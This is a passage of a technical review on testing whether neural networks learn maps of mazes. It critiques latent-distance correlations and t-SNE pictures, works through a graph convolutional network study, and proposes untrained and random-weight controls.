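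Brain researchers have compared more than two rival layouts. In *Identifying representational structure in CA1 to benchmark theoretical models of cognitive mapping*, Lee, Keinath and colleagues (2025) recorded 5,413 neurons in the hippocampus of mice exploring a 75-centimetre square arena. They inserted walls to change the arena into ten different shapes. They then divided the arena into nine parts and measured how similar the neurons' firing was between each pair of parts, both within and between shapes. Finally, they compared this table of similarities with those predicted by different theories.

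In one theory, similarity depends on Euclidean distance; in another, on the distance and direction of nearby walls; and in a third, on where the animal is likely to go next, as in the successor representation. The models based on nearby walls predicted the recordings best, which a correlation with Euclidean distance alone would not have shown. The pattern of similarity was also much the same from mouse to mouse, and became more so with experience.

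### What high Pearson and Spearman scores leave open

Even on an open grid, where walls cannot cause confusion, a high Spearman correlation does not show that a network has preserved the topology, nor does a high Pearson correlation show that it has preserved the ratios of distances. Manir and Oates assume that these correlations do.

A grid's topology depends on which cells are neighbours, but only 180 of the 4,950 pairs of cells on a 10-by-10 grid are neighbours. Suppose a network's latent distances rank all pairs correctly, except that pairs one step apart are tied with pairs two steps apart. Picking out the closest pairs would then not recover the connections, yet the Spearman correlation between latent distance and path distance would still be 0.9996.

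The Pearson correlation can also be high despite large errors in the distance ratios, especially for the shortest and longest distances. In the earlier unary code, latent distance is the square root of Manhattan distance, yet the two have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 on a 10-by-10 grid because a square-root curve is close to a straight line over most of this range.

A separate score for near pairs would reveal the confusion between neighbours and cells two steps apart. It would also identify networks whose latent distances are accurate at only one scale, as in Kong and colleagues' mazes. Quilodrán and colleagues recommend a similar breakdown by distance class to detect nonlinear relations. Correlations tend to fall when the range of distances shrinks, so a score of 0.6 for near pairs may reflect the same precision as 0.9 for all pairs. It is therefore best to compare near-pair scores only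 with those of other networks or layers.

Different parts of the same network can also be accurate at different scales. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) compares latent distances in simulated mazes with the number of steps a search algorithm needs to reach a target. Latent features that retain their spatial arrangement distinguished short distances more finely, while features that summarise the whole scene were more informative at long range. Path distance also depends on which moves are allowed, and the paper shows the step counts both with and without diagonal moves.

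### Three cases where the score misleads

If both correlations are low, Manir and Oates conclude that the network has no coherent map. But an accurate map can still produce a low score if it occupies a small part of the latent vector. In the earlier example, two of the vector's 512 numbers are a cell's exact coordinates on a 10-by-10 grid. If the other 510 vary at random, each as much as a coordinate does, the correlation between latent distance and Euclidean distance is about 0.05.

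A linear probe fitted on more than 512 vectors would give those 510 numbers no weight and recover every position exactly. That many vectors would have to come from repeated visits or several mazes. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains the low score mathematically. As irrelevant dimensions accumulate, the distances they contribute become nearly equal for all pairs and outweigh the distances from the relevant dimensions.

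The latent values that obscure a map need not be random. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two independent properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for more than 50% of the variation and the complicated one for only about 5%. Measured by RSA, the network was very similar to networks that had learned only the simple property and very different from networks that had learned only the complicated one.

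Something similar could happen in a maze. A cell's coordinates are a simple property that the network may receive as input, while its path distances to other cells depend on many walls at once. A network that uses both could therefore have latent distances that mainly reflect the coordinates.

A recurrent network can score high on this correlation without having a map. Suppose an agent walks once along a corridor of 100 cells, moving one cell per time step, and its latent vector is a count of the time steps so far. The distance between any two latent vectors then equals the path distance between the corresponding cells, so the correlation is 1. But the count tracks time rather than position, and would keep rising if the agent stopped or turned back.

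The problem shows up when the agent walks back. If the researcher averages the latent vectors for each cell over the two legs, every cell gets the same average, leaving no variation to correlate. If the researcher treats each moment separately, the correlation falls to about 0.25 rather than zero, because time still tracks position within each leg. Studies of recurrent agents should therefore include repeated visits at different times, and can use a partial correlation to control for the time elapsed between moments.

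Analyses of brain scans have a related problem. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed that the usual method, which estimates activity patterns from noisy scans and then compares them, adds structure to the similarity table that is not in the brain activity.

The score can also stay high when the network fails to represent a change in the environment. Suppose someone builds a wall down the middle of an open 10-by-10 grid, with a door in the fifth row, and the network's latent vectors stay the same. The correlation between latent and Euclidean distances also stays the same, because neither set of distances has changed. But the wall removes nine of the grid's 180 edges and lengthens 1,025 of its 4,950 path distances. In the last row, neighboring cells on opposite sides of the wall go from one move apart to 11.

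Even with path distance, a high correlation does not show that a network represents the wall. Manhattan distances, which are calculated without regard to the wall, still have a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the new path distances. A network whose latent distances closely followed Manhattan distance would therefore score about 0.85 without representing the wall. If the door were at one end of the wall, the correlation would be 0.66. Researchers can test whether the network represents the wall by checking whether latent distances also changed for the pairs whose path distances changed.

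### Criticism of similarity measures

Mazes are unusual in that researchers know the true distances. In most uses of RSA, neither of the systems being compared provides a correct answer, so nobody can say whether a score of 0.87 is high. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) studies speech, which also has a known geometry. Vowels occupy positions on a two-dimensional plane, and standard signal processing can measure their coordinates from a recording. The paper uses RSA to compare distances on this plane with distances in 27 representations of speech, across 15 languages.

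Pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90. Simple spectral features that involve no learning scored 0.85, and networks with random weights scored 0.50. These figures don't carry over to mazes, but they show that a score of 0.90 can mean little without a comparison, because features that involve no training can score almost as high.

The choice of vowels affected the results by more than the advantage being measured. In English, trained models had an average advantage of about 0.05 over spectral features, but two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would typically have reported advantages 0.15 apart. Using more vowels did not change the average advantage. Merging the 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so the coarser comparison made the weak representations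 look better than they were. A maze study that averages cells into rooms, or samples only cells along corridors, could have the same problems.

Khaous and Wisniewski also examined the choice of layer. A deep network has many layers and a simple baseline may have only one, so reporting the best layer of each gives the network more chances to score well by luck. They estimate that this accounted for 46% of the reported margin.

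Much of the earlier debate was about which measure to use. The main alternatives to RSA are centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares inner products instead of distances, and Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of points to fit the other. Khaous and Wisniewski found that all three measures ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. These correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 when they left out the untrained networks and other controls.

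*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites studies in which similarity measures often disagree, and describes a bias that pushes CKA towards its maximum when there are few items and many dimensions. A maze with 100 cells and latent vectors of 512 numbers meets both conditions. The paper also notes that RSA, CKA and Procrustes analysis reflect what a linear decoder could read from a system, and were not meant to show that two systems work in the same way.

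*Contravariance Theory* (2026) is more optimistic. It agrees that RSA and CKA respond to features that are irrelevant to a network's task, and that two networks can match closely under a linear mapping and still have a low RSA score. But it argues that researchers can correct for the irrelevant features and recover a geometry that the task determines. For a maze network, such a correction might recover the map from among 510 irrelevant numbers, if the researcher could tell which features the task requires.

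## What t-SNE pictures of a latent space can show

Papers on navigation networks often accompany a latent-distance correlation with a picture that has one dot for each latent vector. These pictures are usually drawn with t-SNE. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method, which is designed to keep near neighbours together when it places the vectors in two or three dimensions. If the dots are coloured by their place in the maze and the colours form an orderly patchwork, the picture can look like the network's map of the maze. How far it can be read that way depends on how t-SNE works.

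### How t-SNE places the dots

1. Turn latent distances into neighbour probabilities. The probability that vector xᵢ would pick xⱼ as its neighbour falls off with distance along a bell curve of width σᵢ:

   p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over every k except i.

2. Set the widths. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until i's probabilities are as spread out as an equal choice among that many neighbours.
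3. Average the two directions, so that pᵢⱼ = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n for n vectors.
4. Give each vector a dot yᵢ in the plane, and calculate similarities between dots with a different curve, which has a heavier tail:

   qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs of different dots.

5. Move the dots in small steps (gradient descent) to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), which measures how badly the q values match the p values. Each step pulls two dots together if p is larger than q and pushes them apart if q is larger.

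The heavy tail keeps the dots from crowding together in the middle, since a plane has much less room than a space of 512 dimensions. It also stretches gaps. With σ = 1, and leaving aside the normalising sums, latent distances of 1 and 3 give similarities of 0.61 and 0.011. The curve for the dots reaches those values at distances of 0.8 and 9.4, so a pair three times as far apart as another in the latent space ends up nearly twelve times as far apart in the picture.

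Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each vector. A value of 30 is common, but in a maze of 100 cells, 30 neighbours cover almost a third of the maze. Each σᵢ adapts to the density of vectors around it, so tight and loose groups appear at similar sizes in the picture.

Different random starting positions can also produce different pictures of the same vectors, because the divergence has many local minima. Many researchers therefore start from the result of principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method described below. The broad arrangement of the finished picture may then come more from PCA than from t-SNE.

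For two cells far apart in latent space, p is almost zero whether the distance is 20 or 80. The algorithm pushes their dots apart in either case, and where they end up depends mostly on the starting positions and the dots in between. At horizon 1, for example, the latent distances in Kong and colleagues' network did not order far pairs at all, but any t-SNE picture would still have to assign positions to the far cells.

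Dots that are close together are better evidence, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but the evidence is still weak. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) cites a proof that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. Some dots are close together only because the picture has no room to place them farther apart.

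*Ptolemy* (2026), a system that draws a map of data analyses, uses UMAP, a relative of t-SNE that pulls neighbours together more strongly. It treats closeness on the map as reliable and absolute position as meaningless. It reads long distances only ordinally, so points far apart are taken to be unrelated, but doubling the distance does not mean they are twice as unrelated. Even this ordinal reading is too strong for t-SNE. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, warns that distances between clusters in such pictures do not indicate the original distances at all.

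### False gaps and missing distances

Bergam and colleagues proved that the strength of clusters can't be inferred from a t-SNE picture. Their argument uses the first step of t-SNE, which turns latent distances into probabilities. Adding the same constant C to every squared latent distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction for each probability by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same, and so do the pictures that t-SNE could converge to.

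To see what this means for a maze, suppose a network's latent vector for each cell of an open 10-by-10 grid is just the cell's two coordinates. Latent distances then run from 1 for neighbours to 12.7 for opposite corners. Now give each cell 100 more numbers, all zero except for one that belongs to that cell alone and equals √5,000. This adds 10,000 to every squared distance, so neighbours are now 100.0 apart and opposite corners 100.8. The cells have become almost equidistant, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same pictures as before. The Spearman correlation with Euclidean distance is also still 1. (The same property can be useful when irrelevant dimensions add nearly equal amounts to every pair, because t-SNE then filters them out.)

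Tiny changes to the data can also produce a very different picture. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the distances by at most about 1%, and got strikingly different pictures depending on the change. This matters because high-dimensional vectors are often close to equidistant. Adding a single point can also hide clusters. In a set of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, t-SNE showed two clear clusters until the researchers added one point at the average of the data. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the picture.

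False gaps are more of a danger in mazes, because they look like walls. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds in a plane and ran t-SNE at perplexities of 5 and 50. The data were already two-dimensional, so an accurate picture would have reproduced them, but t-SNE moved points from the overlap to the edges of separate clusters. At the low perplexity, it also broke the clouds into many small pieces, in arbitrary places. Liu and colleagues traced both faults to the way an input's best position in the picture can jump as the input moves smoothly through the original space.

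They offer two scores for finding unreliable dots, and recommend raising the perplexity until the fragmentation levels off. A maze allows a more direct check. If two groups of dots seem to be separated by a wall, the latent distances between neighbouring cells on opposite sides of the gap should be larger than those between neighbouring cells elsewhere.

A point that is far from all the others in the original data can look close to them in a t-SNE picture. Bergam and colleagues proved that, when there are many points, t-SNE cannot separate one point from the others by more than about 3.3 times the width of the group they form, however extreme the original data. In practice the ratio was seldom above 0.2. A storeroom at the end of a very long corridor would therefore look close to the rest of the building, even if the network represented the corridor's length perfectly.

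Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, nevertheless rate t-SNE as well suited to finding outliers, citing a user study in which it and UMAP worked best for this. The two findings are partly compatible, since a dot can stand apart from its neighbours without being at the right distance. But t-SNE does not always keep outliers apart. When Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate.

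### A colour gradient without learning

Suppose a researcher colours the cells of a 10-by-10 maze so that they get redder from left to right and bluer from top to bottom. A network with random weights turns each cell's coordinates into 512 numbers. Even without training, its output changes gradually with the coordinates, so neighbouring cells get similar vectors. t-SNE plots these vectors as dots near one another, and if each dot has its cell's colour, the colours shade smoothly across the picture.

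The gradient would appear even if t-SNE received the coordinates directly, without a network. It would also remain however the walls changed. Like a low p-value in the Mantel test, a smooth gradient rules out little more than a random assignment of vectors to places.

Manir and Oates, and Kong and colleagues, used t-SNE to plot networks that received positions as input, so both networks could have produced fairly orderly colours before any training. Plotting each untrained network with the same settings would show how much training changed the plot.

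Colouring the dots by path distance from the entrance would also help. Two cells on opposite sides of a long wall may have very different colours despite their similar coordinates. If the network merely passes coordinates along, dots with very different colours will appear side by side wherever there is such a wall. If the dots are grouped by colour instead, the vectors contain some information about the walls, which is worth measuring.

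### When PCA is the better picture

PCA finds the direction in latent space along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. A PCA picture plots each vector's position along the first two directions. Because the method is linear, straight lines stay straight, and points evenly spaced along a line stay evenly spaced. PCA has no random start, and it gives the share of the total variance that the picture includes.

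PCA's errors are also easier to reason about. Projecting vectors onto a plane can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two dots that are far apart in a PCA picture are at least that far apart in latent space. Dots that overlap, however, may be well separated along a third or later direction. This is nearly the reverse of t-SNE, where closeness is more trustworthy than gaps.

In the example with 100 added numbers per cell, PCA also draws a perfect grid. But PCA, unlike t-SNE, also provides the share of the variance that the picture's two directions hold, and here the share is only 2.3%, which shows how much the picture leaves out. A picture with a low share can still be useful. De Bodt and colleagues plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations, and the first two PCA components held only 5.8% of the variance. The ends of the main axes still corresponded to Africa, Europe,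 South Asia and East Asia, with many people of mixed ancestry in between. t-SNE and UMAP formed separate clusters, and can put a person with parents from two continents inside one of them.

Across four datasets, de Bodt and colleagues found that t-SNE best preserved each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, had the highest correlations between the original distances and those in the picture. One dataset contained 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, ordered in time much like positions along a corridor. t-SNE broke this continuous order into clusters, while methods based on random walks between neighbouring points preserved it.

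PCA usually gives a better first picture of an open grid than t-SNE does. If the latent vectors are coordinates, PCA reproduces the grid exactly. With the unary code described earlier, in which squared latent distance equals Manhattan distance, the grid is still recognisable and the picture captures 62% of the variance, but the outer rows and columns are squeezed together.

PCA does worse when the latent vectors follow a winding route. It plots a straight corridor of ten cells, in the same kind of code, as an arch, which a reader could mistake for a bend in the corridor. De Bodt and colleagues warn of such horseshoe shapes in related methods. In a maze with many turns, PCA may also plot distant corridors on top of one another. t-SNE is then more useful if the question is only which cells have similar vectors.

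### How researchers draw and report these pictures

Many researchers use t-SNE for questions it can't answer. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Over 40% gave no reason for their choice of method, and nearly all left out settings such as the perplexity and the random seed. Papers often chose an unsuitable method for comparing distances between clusters, among other tasks. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found this mistake to be common. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 practitioners, three of whom said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. Using PCA instead doesn't by itself prevent misuse, since about half of the papers that used it applied it to unsuitable tasks.

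Kong and colleagues are more careful. They state the settings for their three-dimensional pictures (a perplexity of 30, PCA initialisation and a random seed of 0) and fit each maze and horizon separately. These pictures showed connections that were hidden in the two-dimensional versions. They warn that "projection coordinates are not physical distances", and they calculate the correlations they report from the original latent vectors.

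They also turn each picture to match the maze. t-SNE has no preferred orientation, so a good map can come out upside down or mirrored. Procrustes alignment corrects this by finding the rotation or reflection R and the scale s that minimise

Σᵢ ‖s R yᵢ − mᵢ‖²,

where mᵢ is the true position of cell i, and both the dots and the cells are centred on zero. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives the best R directly. Because the whole picture turns as one rigid piece, alignment can't mend a broken arrangement. With only four or five rooms, however, the best rotation of a random arrangement can look quite convincing, so the remaining misfit should be compared with that of shuffled rooms.

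Researchers outside navigation follow some of the same rules. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studied how a language model's latent vectors change as it works through arithmetic problems. The study used projections such as t-SNE and UMAP only for pictures and calculated every measurement from the original 768-number vectors. It also fixed the random seed at 42, which makes a picture reproducible but does not show that it is typical, so it helps to repeat the plot with other seeds and perplexities.

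De Bodt and colleagues treat such pictures as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Wijmans and colleagues' t-SNE plot for their blind agents, which shows clusters that correspond to collisions, is a reasonable use of this kind. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend reporting what share of each point's nearest neighbours the picture preserves, and leaving numbers off the axes so that readers are less tempted to measure distances. For a maze, a researcher can skip the picture and count how many of each cell's nearest latent vectors belong to cells one move away.

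## A graph network for mazes and its correlation of 0.90

Manir and Oates offer a t-SNE plot and a latent-distance correlation as evidence that their maze network contains a mental map. They also claim that such maps arise from second-order learning, which is learning that changes how a system learns. The idea comes from a theory of how evolution could have produced mental representations in animals.

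### Why learning to learn might favour maps

Natural selection acts on what an animal does, and many different brains could produce the same behaviour. In a world that never changed, selection would therefore not favour a brain whose structure resembles the animal's surroundings. Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2015), in *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation*, argue that this changes once the animal has to learn. A single event, such as a tree falling across a path, can make many of the animal's responses wrong at once. If one part of the brain corresponds to that path, changing that part can correct all of them. Otherwise the animal has to relearn them one by one. Selection for learning should therefore favour brains whose parts correspond to parts of the environment, although Arnold and colleagues accept that such brains may need more resources to run and so may not evolve.

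That accounts for structure an animal is born with. A map of a particular maze has to come from the animal's own experience, so Arnold and colleagues apply the same argument to second-order learning, in which experience changes what an animal learns from later observations. Their example is a maze with three routes to food, in which the short and medium routes join some way before the end. A rat that has explored the maze finds the short route blocked. It should switch to the medium route if the block is before the junction, and to the long route if the block is after it. A rat that chooses correctly straight away has learned a great deal from one look at the block, which it could not have done before exploring. They think second-order learning is possible in principle without a map but infeasible in practice, so selection for it should favour the ability to form maps.

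The researchers tested this by evolving small neural networks in grid worlds. The networks could contain circuits that changed how other circuits learned, which is called second-order learning. Some networks evolved to solve the detour maze, and every solution the researchers observed used second-order learning and stored the maze's layout in the network's connections or activity. But the researchers had supplied grids of neurons modelled on the rat hippocampus, which made such solutions easier to reach.

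A comparison from a different task gives better evidence about cause. Networks had to predict the actions of a partner whose behaviour depended on a few hidden bits. When the bits changed during the interaction, which made the task second-order, small sets of connections evolved to encode individual bits. When the bits stayed constant, the networks still learned to predict the partner, but no such encoding was evident.

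### The network and its controller

Manir and Oates use ordinary gradient training instead of evolution. Their GCN learns to label each cell in an open 10-by-10 grid as on or off the shortest path. Each cell has five input features: its x and y coordinates, the number of blocked connections around it, and its original and current numbers of neighbours.

An open grid has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners, and every cell lies on at least one of them. The labels therefore mark whichever path the search algorithm happened to return. Because the grid, the start and the goal never change during this training, the network could learn the labels from the coordinates alone.

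The second network, called the controller, is a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without graph structure. It receives all the GCN's weights and the GCN's outputs for a new maze, and computes new weights. According to the main text, the controller adds a correction to the old weights, but in the pseudocode its output replaces them. The controller trains on mazes with some connections removed, while the original GCN stays fixed.

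On three new mazes, the GCN labelled 61% of cells correctly with its original weights and 93.6% with the controller's weights. Its binary cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from about 1.08 to 0.42. In the GCN's first layer, the latent-distance correlation was 0.904 (Pearson) or 0.909 (Spearman).

Other evidence besides those two correlations supports calling this a map. The main experiment did not train the network to preserve distances or report positions, and the network could have solved the task with one number per cell that separated path from non-path. In the t-SNE plots, neighbouring cells tend to lie together and the path cells form a compact group, which suggests that the network encoded both where a cell is and whether it is on the path. In another experiment, the correlation stayed high on grids larger than any in training. When Manir and Oates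 replaced the input features with random numbers, the correlation and the accuracy fell together, as expected if the controller depends on a map.

### How coordinates pass through an untrained layer

A high correlation shows that the internal geometry matches the layout, but not that training produced the match. Manir and Oates report no untrained control. What one would show can be worked out fairly well from how a GCN layer works. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, give the standard rule:

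hᵢ′ = ReLU( Σⱼ hⱼW / √(dᵢdⱼ) ), summed over cell i itself and its neighbours.

Here hⱼ is cell j's vector, dⱼ is its number of neighbours plus one, W is the table of learned weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Suppose for simplicity that the layer takes a plain average over a cell and its neighbours. A cell in column x, away from the edges, has one neighbour in column x − 1, one in column x + 1 and two in its own column. The average is

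[x + x + x + (x − 1) + (x + 1)] / 5 = x,

and the same holds for rows. Averaging therefore leaves the coordinates of all 64 interior cells exactly as they were. It moves the other cells along an edge inwards by a quarter of a cell, and corner cells by a third in each direction. Kipf and Welling's weighting gives nearly the same result. The 36 cells at least two steps from the edge do not move at all, and the largest shift takes the goal from (9, 9) to about (7.9, 7.9).

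The layer then multiplies these averages by W, which is random before training. Let v be the difference between two cells' averaged features, and let W have m columns of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance σ². Each column turns v into a single number whose expected square is σ²‖v‖², so over all m columns

E‖vW‖² = mσ²‖v‖².

On average, the layer multiplies the squared distance between any two cells by the same constant, which does not affect the correlation. A layer with few columns can depart from this average by stretching the grid more in one direction than another. But even if a layer kept only the column numbers, and so gave all ten cells in a column the same latent vector, its latent distances would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with Euclidean distance.

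ReLU distorts the distances only a little. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that, for a wide enough layer, the squared distance between inputs a and b becomes approximately

½‖a − b‖² + ‖a‖‖b‖(sin θ − θ cos θ)/π,

where θ is the angle between them. Coordinates in the maze are never negative, so θ is at most 90 degrees. With that limit, the formula makes every latent distance between 0.71 and 0.81 times the input distance. If a very wide random layer received only the coordinates of a 10-by-10 grid, the Pearson correlation would have to be at least 0.98.

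The real layer also receives neighbour counts and shifts the cells near the edges, which should lower the figure slightly. Its width is unknown, and a narrow layer could score well below 0.98. Still, a score of 0.90 is about what one would expect before any training. Training may even have lowered it, because training on the labels tends to bring path cells together, and the two ends of the path are the farthest-apart cells in the grid. If the path cells do form a compact group in the first layer, that layer distorts the grid's layout.

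The choice of layer is another reason to attribute the correlation to the input coordinates. The first layer combines each cell only with its immediate neighbours. Without coordinates, its only inputs would be counts of neighbours and blocked connections. Most interior cells of an open grid would then have identical latent vectors, and the layer could not distinguish a cell near the start from one near the goal. The network receives the coordinates as input, so Manir and Oates's statement that the map appears "without explicit supervision on coordinates" is true only of the labels.

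The pictures have the same weakness, as well as the general limits of t-SNE. In one, each dot's colour depends on x + 10y, which changes by 10 from one row to the next but by only 1 from one column to the next. A smooth gradient therefore mostly shows that the network kept the row number. Clusters can also appear without training. According to *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings* (2022), graph networks with random weights group the atoms of molecules by their number of neighbours. The maze network receives the number of neighbours directly.

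The paper's inconsistency about Euclidean and Manhattan distance matters little for the 0.90, because the two correlate at 0.97 on an open 10-by-10 grid.

### Larger grids

Manir and Oates also trained a GCN on 8-by-8 grids and measured the correlation on larger grids without walls. It was 0.946 on a 10-by-10 grid, 0.956 on 12 by 12 and 0.962 on 14 by 14. Adding 10-by-10 grids to the training raised the last two figures by only about 0.001. They conclude that the network learned general spatial principles.

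In this experiment, however, the latent space was trained to preserve distances in the grid. The high scores show that the network did this on larger grids, but they are not evidence that maps emerge without such training. The network also received each cell's row and column as input. A layer that only passes these coordinates along works equally well for row 14 and row 8, because multiplying by the same weights continues the pattern past the largest training grid.

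Such a layer could also explain why the scores rose with grid size. Averaging disturbs the coordinates mainly at the edges, and edge cells make up 36% of a 10-by-10 grid but 27% of a 14-by-14 one.

### Random numbers in place of features

The most informative experiment keeps the mazes' connections but replaces every cell's features with random numbers. With the normal features, the adapted GCN had an average correlation of about 0.86 and an accuracy of about 91%. The results with random features are below.

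| Maze | Correlation | Accuracy before adaptation | Accuracy after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 72% | 78% | 0.56 | 1.81 |
| 2 | −0.06 | 55% | 70% | 0.68 | 3.07 |
| 3 | −0.06 | 54% | 78% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Manir and Oates call these mazes "non-isomorphic", but the graphs are unchanged, with the same cells joined to the same neighbours. Yet the geometry has disappeared, which strongly suggests that it came from the input features and not from the connections, as the calculation for an untrained layer predicts. The result does not rule out that another GCN could recover a maze's layout from its connections, because this one had learned to rely on coordinates.

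They interpret the fall in accuracy as evidence that the controller uses the match between latent space and maze, which would support the claim that the network navigates by its map. But the coordinates are the only features that mark the start and the goal, so with random features the network has no direct indication of which two corners the path should join. The delivery robot with the shuffled table, which has no map, would fail in the same way if someone replaced the names on the walls with random ones.

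A fairer test would leave the coordinates readable while changing the distances between latent vectors. For example, a researcher could strongly stretch the first layer's outputs in one direction and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the stretch. The GCN's labels would stay the same, but the latent-distance correlation would fall. If a controller trained on this version adapted just as well, it would not depend on the distances that the correlation measures.

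Adaptation also raised accuracy in all three mazes, from an average of 60% to 75%, although none of the correlations was above zero. The controller can therefore improve its accuracy without a map. However, the loss rose sharply in two mazes and hardly changed in the third. The adapted network made fewer mistakes, but it was very confident in some of them.

### What 93.6% accuracy means

A shortest path across an open 10-by-10 grid covers 19 of its 100 cells, so a program that labels every cell "off the path" is right for 81% of cells without ever finding a route. Walls can make the path longer and lower this baseline, to 77% for a path of 23 cells. An accuracy of 93.6% is a real improvement on the baseline, but 61% is much worse. All three accuracies after adaptation with random features are also below 81%, so the gains there may mean only that the network answered "off the path" more often.

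For a path of 19 cells, giving every cell a 19% chance of being on the path would produce a loss of 0.49. The adapted network's loss of 0.42 is only slightly better. When Manir and Oates also gave the controller the first layer's activations, the loss fell to 0.23, which is clearly better, but the accuracy stayed at 93.6%.

At 93.6% accuracy, about six of the 100 cells in each maze are labelled wrongly. If all six were on the path, nearly a third of the route would be missing. The evaluation scores each cell separately and does not check whether the cells labelled "on the path" join the start to the goal. The randomly generated mazes are also not guaranteed to have a route. At the highest setting, the program removes 90 of the 180 connections, leaving too few to link all 100 cells, which takes at least 99.

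If the GCN had repeated the path it learned in training, it would have scored at least 66% on any maze whose shortest path also has 19 cells, because the two paths always share the start and the goal. One likely reason it scored only 61% is the feature that counts blocked connections. This feature is always zero on the open training grid, so gradient training never changes the first-layer weights attached to it, and they keep their random starting values. In a maze with walls, the feature is no longer zero and those weights disturb the output. A controller could partly correct the output by cancelling those weights, without using any information about the maze's layout.

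The controller was also trained on labelled mazes with walls, while the plain GCN was trained only on mazes without them. This extra training data may explain some of the gap between 61% and 93.6%. Training a plain GCN on the same walled mazes would show how much the controller itself contributes. The controller may well contribute something, because it reads the outputs for the whole maze at once, whereas a GCN needs 18 layers to carry information between opposite corners.

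A final experiment replaces path labels with values. Each cell's reward is the sum of its coordinates, and the GCN predicts the total reward available on the way to the goal. On an open grid this total depends only on x + y, so coordinates are again enough to predict it. After Manir and Oates flipped the sign of some rewards at random, adaptation reduced the average error from 14.7 to 5.0. The share of cells where the network chose the best move rose from 25% to 66.7%. The values are defined for only two moves, down and right, so a random choice would be right about half the time. These results are further evidence that the controller improves performance, but Manir and Oates give no latent-distance correlation for this experiment.

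### Whether second-order learning caused the map

Second-order learning cannot explain the 0.904 correlation or any map in the GCN's first layer, because Manir and Oates train the GCN on the open grid and measure its correlation before they train the controller. Training the controller never changes the original GCN. Manir and Oates report only one correlation for an adapted network on path labelling with normal features. It is lower, at about 0.86, but it comes from different mazes.

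Arnold and colleagues propose that selection for second-order learning shapes the learner beneath it. Testing this with gradient training would require the controller's success to influence the GCN. A researcher could start two groups of GCNs from the same random weights and input features, then train one only to label paths and the other also to be easy for the controller to adapt. If the second group came to match the maze more closely, second-order learning would be a plausible cause. This would resemble Arnold and colleagues' comparison between partners whose hidden bits changed and partners whose bits stayed constant.

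Manir and Oates also suggest the reverse, that a map in the base network makes second-order learning possible. Their design suits this idea better, but the random features remove both the map and the information needed for the task. The inconsistency about how the controller updates the weights also matters here, because if the controller's output replaces the old weights, the adapted network need not keep any of the base network's map.

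### Controls that would decide the matter

The easiest control is to measure the same correlation before training and repeat the measurement with many sets of starting weights, because a narrow random layer can stretch the grid by chance. If the trained network's 0.904 fell within the range of the untrained scores, the correlation would not be evidence that training had created a map.

Researchers can also use random weights to test whether the task requires a trained geometry. They can freeze a random first layer, train only the later ones and compare the accuracy with that of a fully trained network. Bui, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks*, did something similar with networks that classify documents in the CiteSeer citation network. A fully trained GCN reached 70.9% accuracy. A network with a trained input stage and classifier,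 but with graph layers that only multiplied each feature by a random number, reached 70.8%. Accuracy was only 55.9% when the fixed random weights also mixed the features together. An ordinary GCN layer mixes features in this way, so a maze network might need its trained weights even if they add nothing to the correlation.

Removing the coordinates would test whether a GCN can build a map from connections. The cells would still need labels, because otherwise a GCN gives cells in mirror-image positions on an open grid the same latent vector. Arbitrary identity codes would distinguish the cells without encoding their positions. This version would also need an untrained control, because a GCN can group connected nodes without training. Kipf and Welling gave identity codes to the 34 members of a karate club and passed them through a three-layer GCN with random weights, and the output still placed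 members of the same social group near one another.

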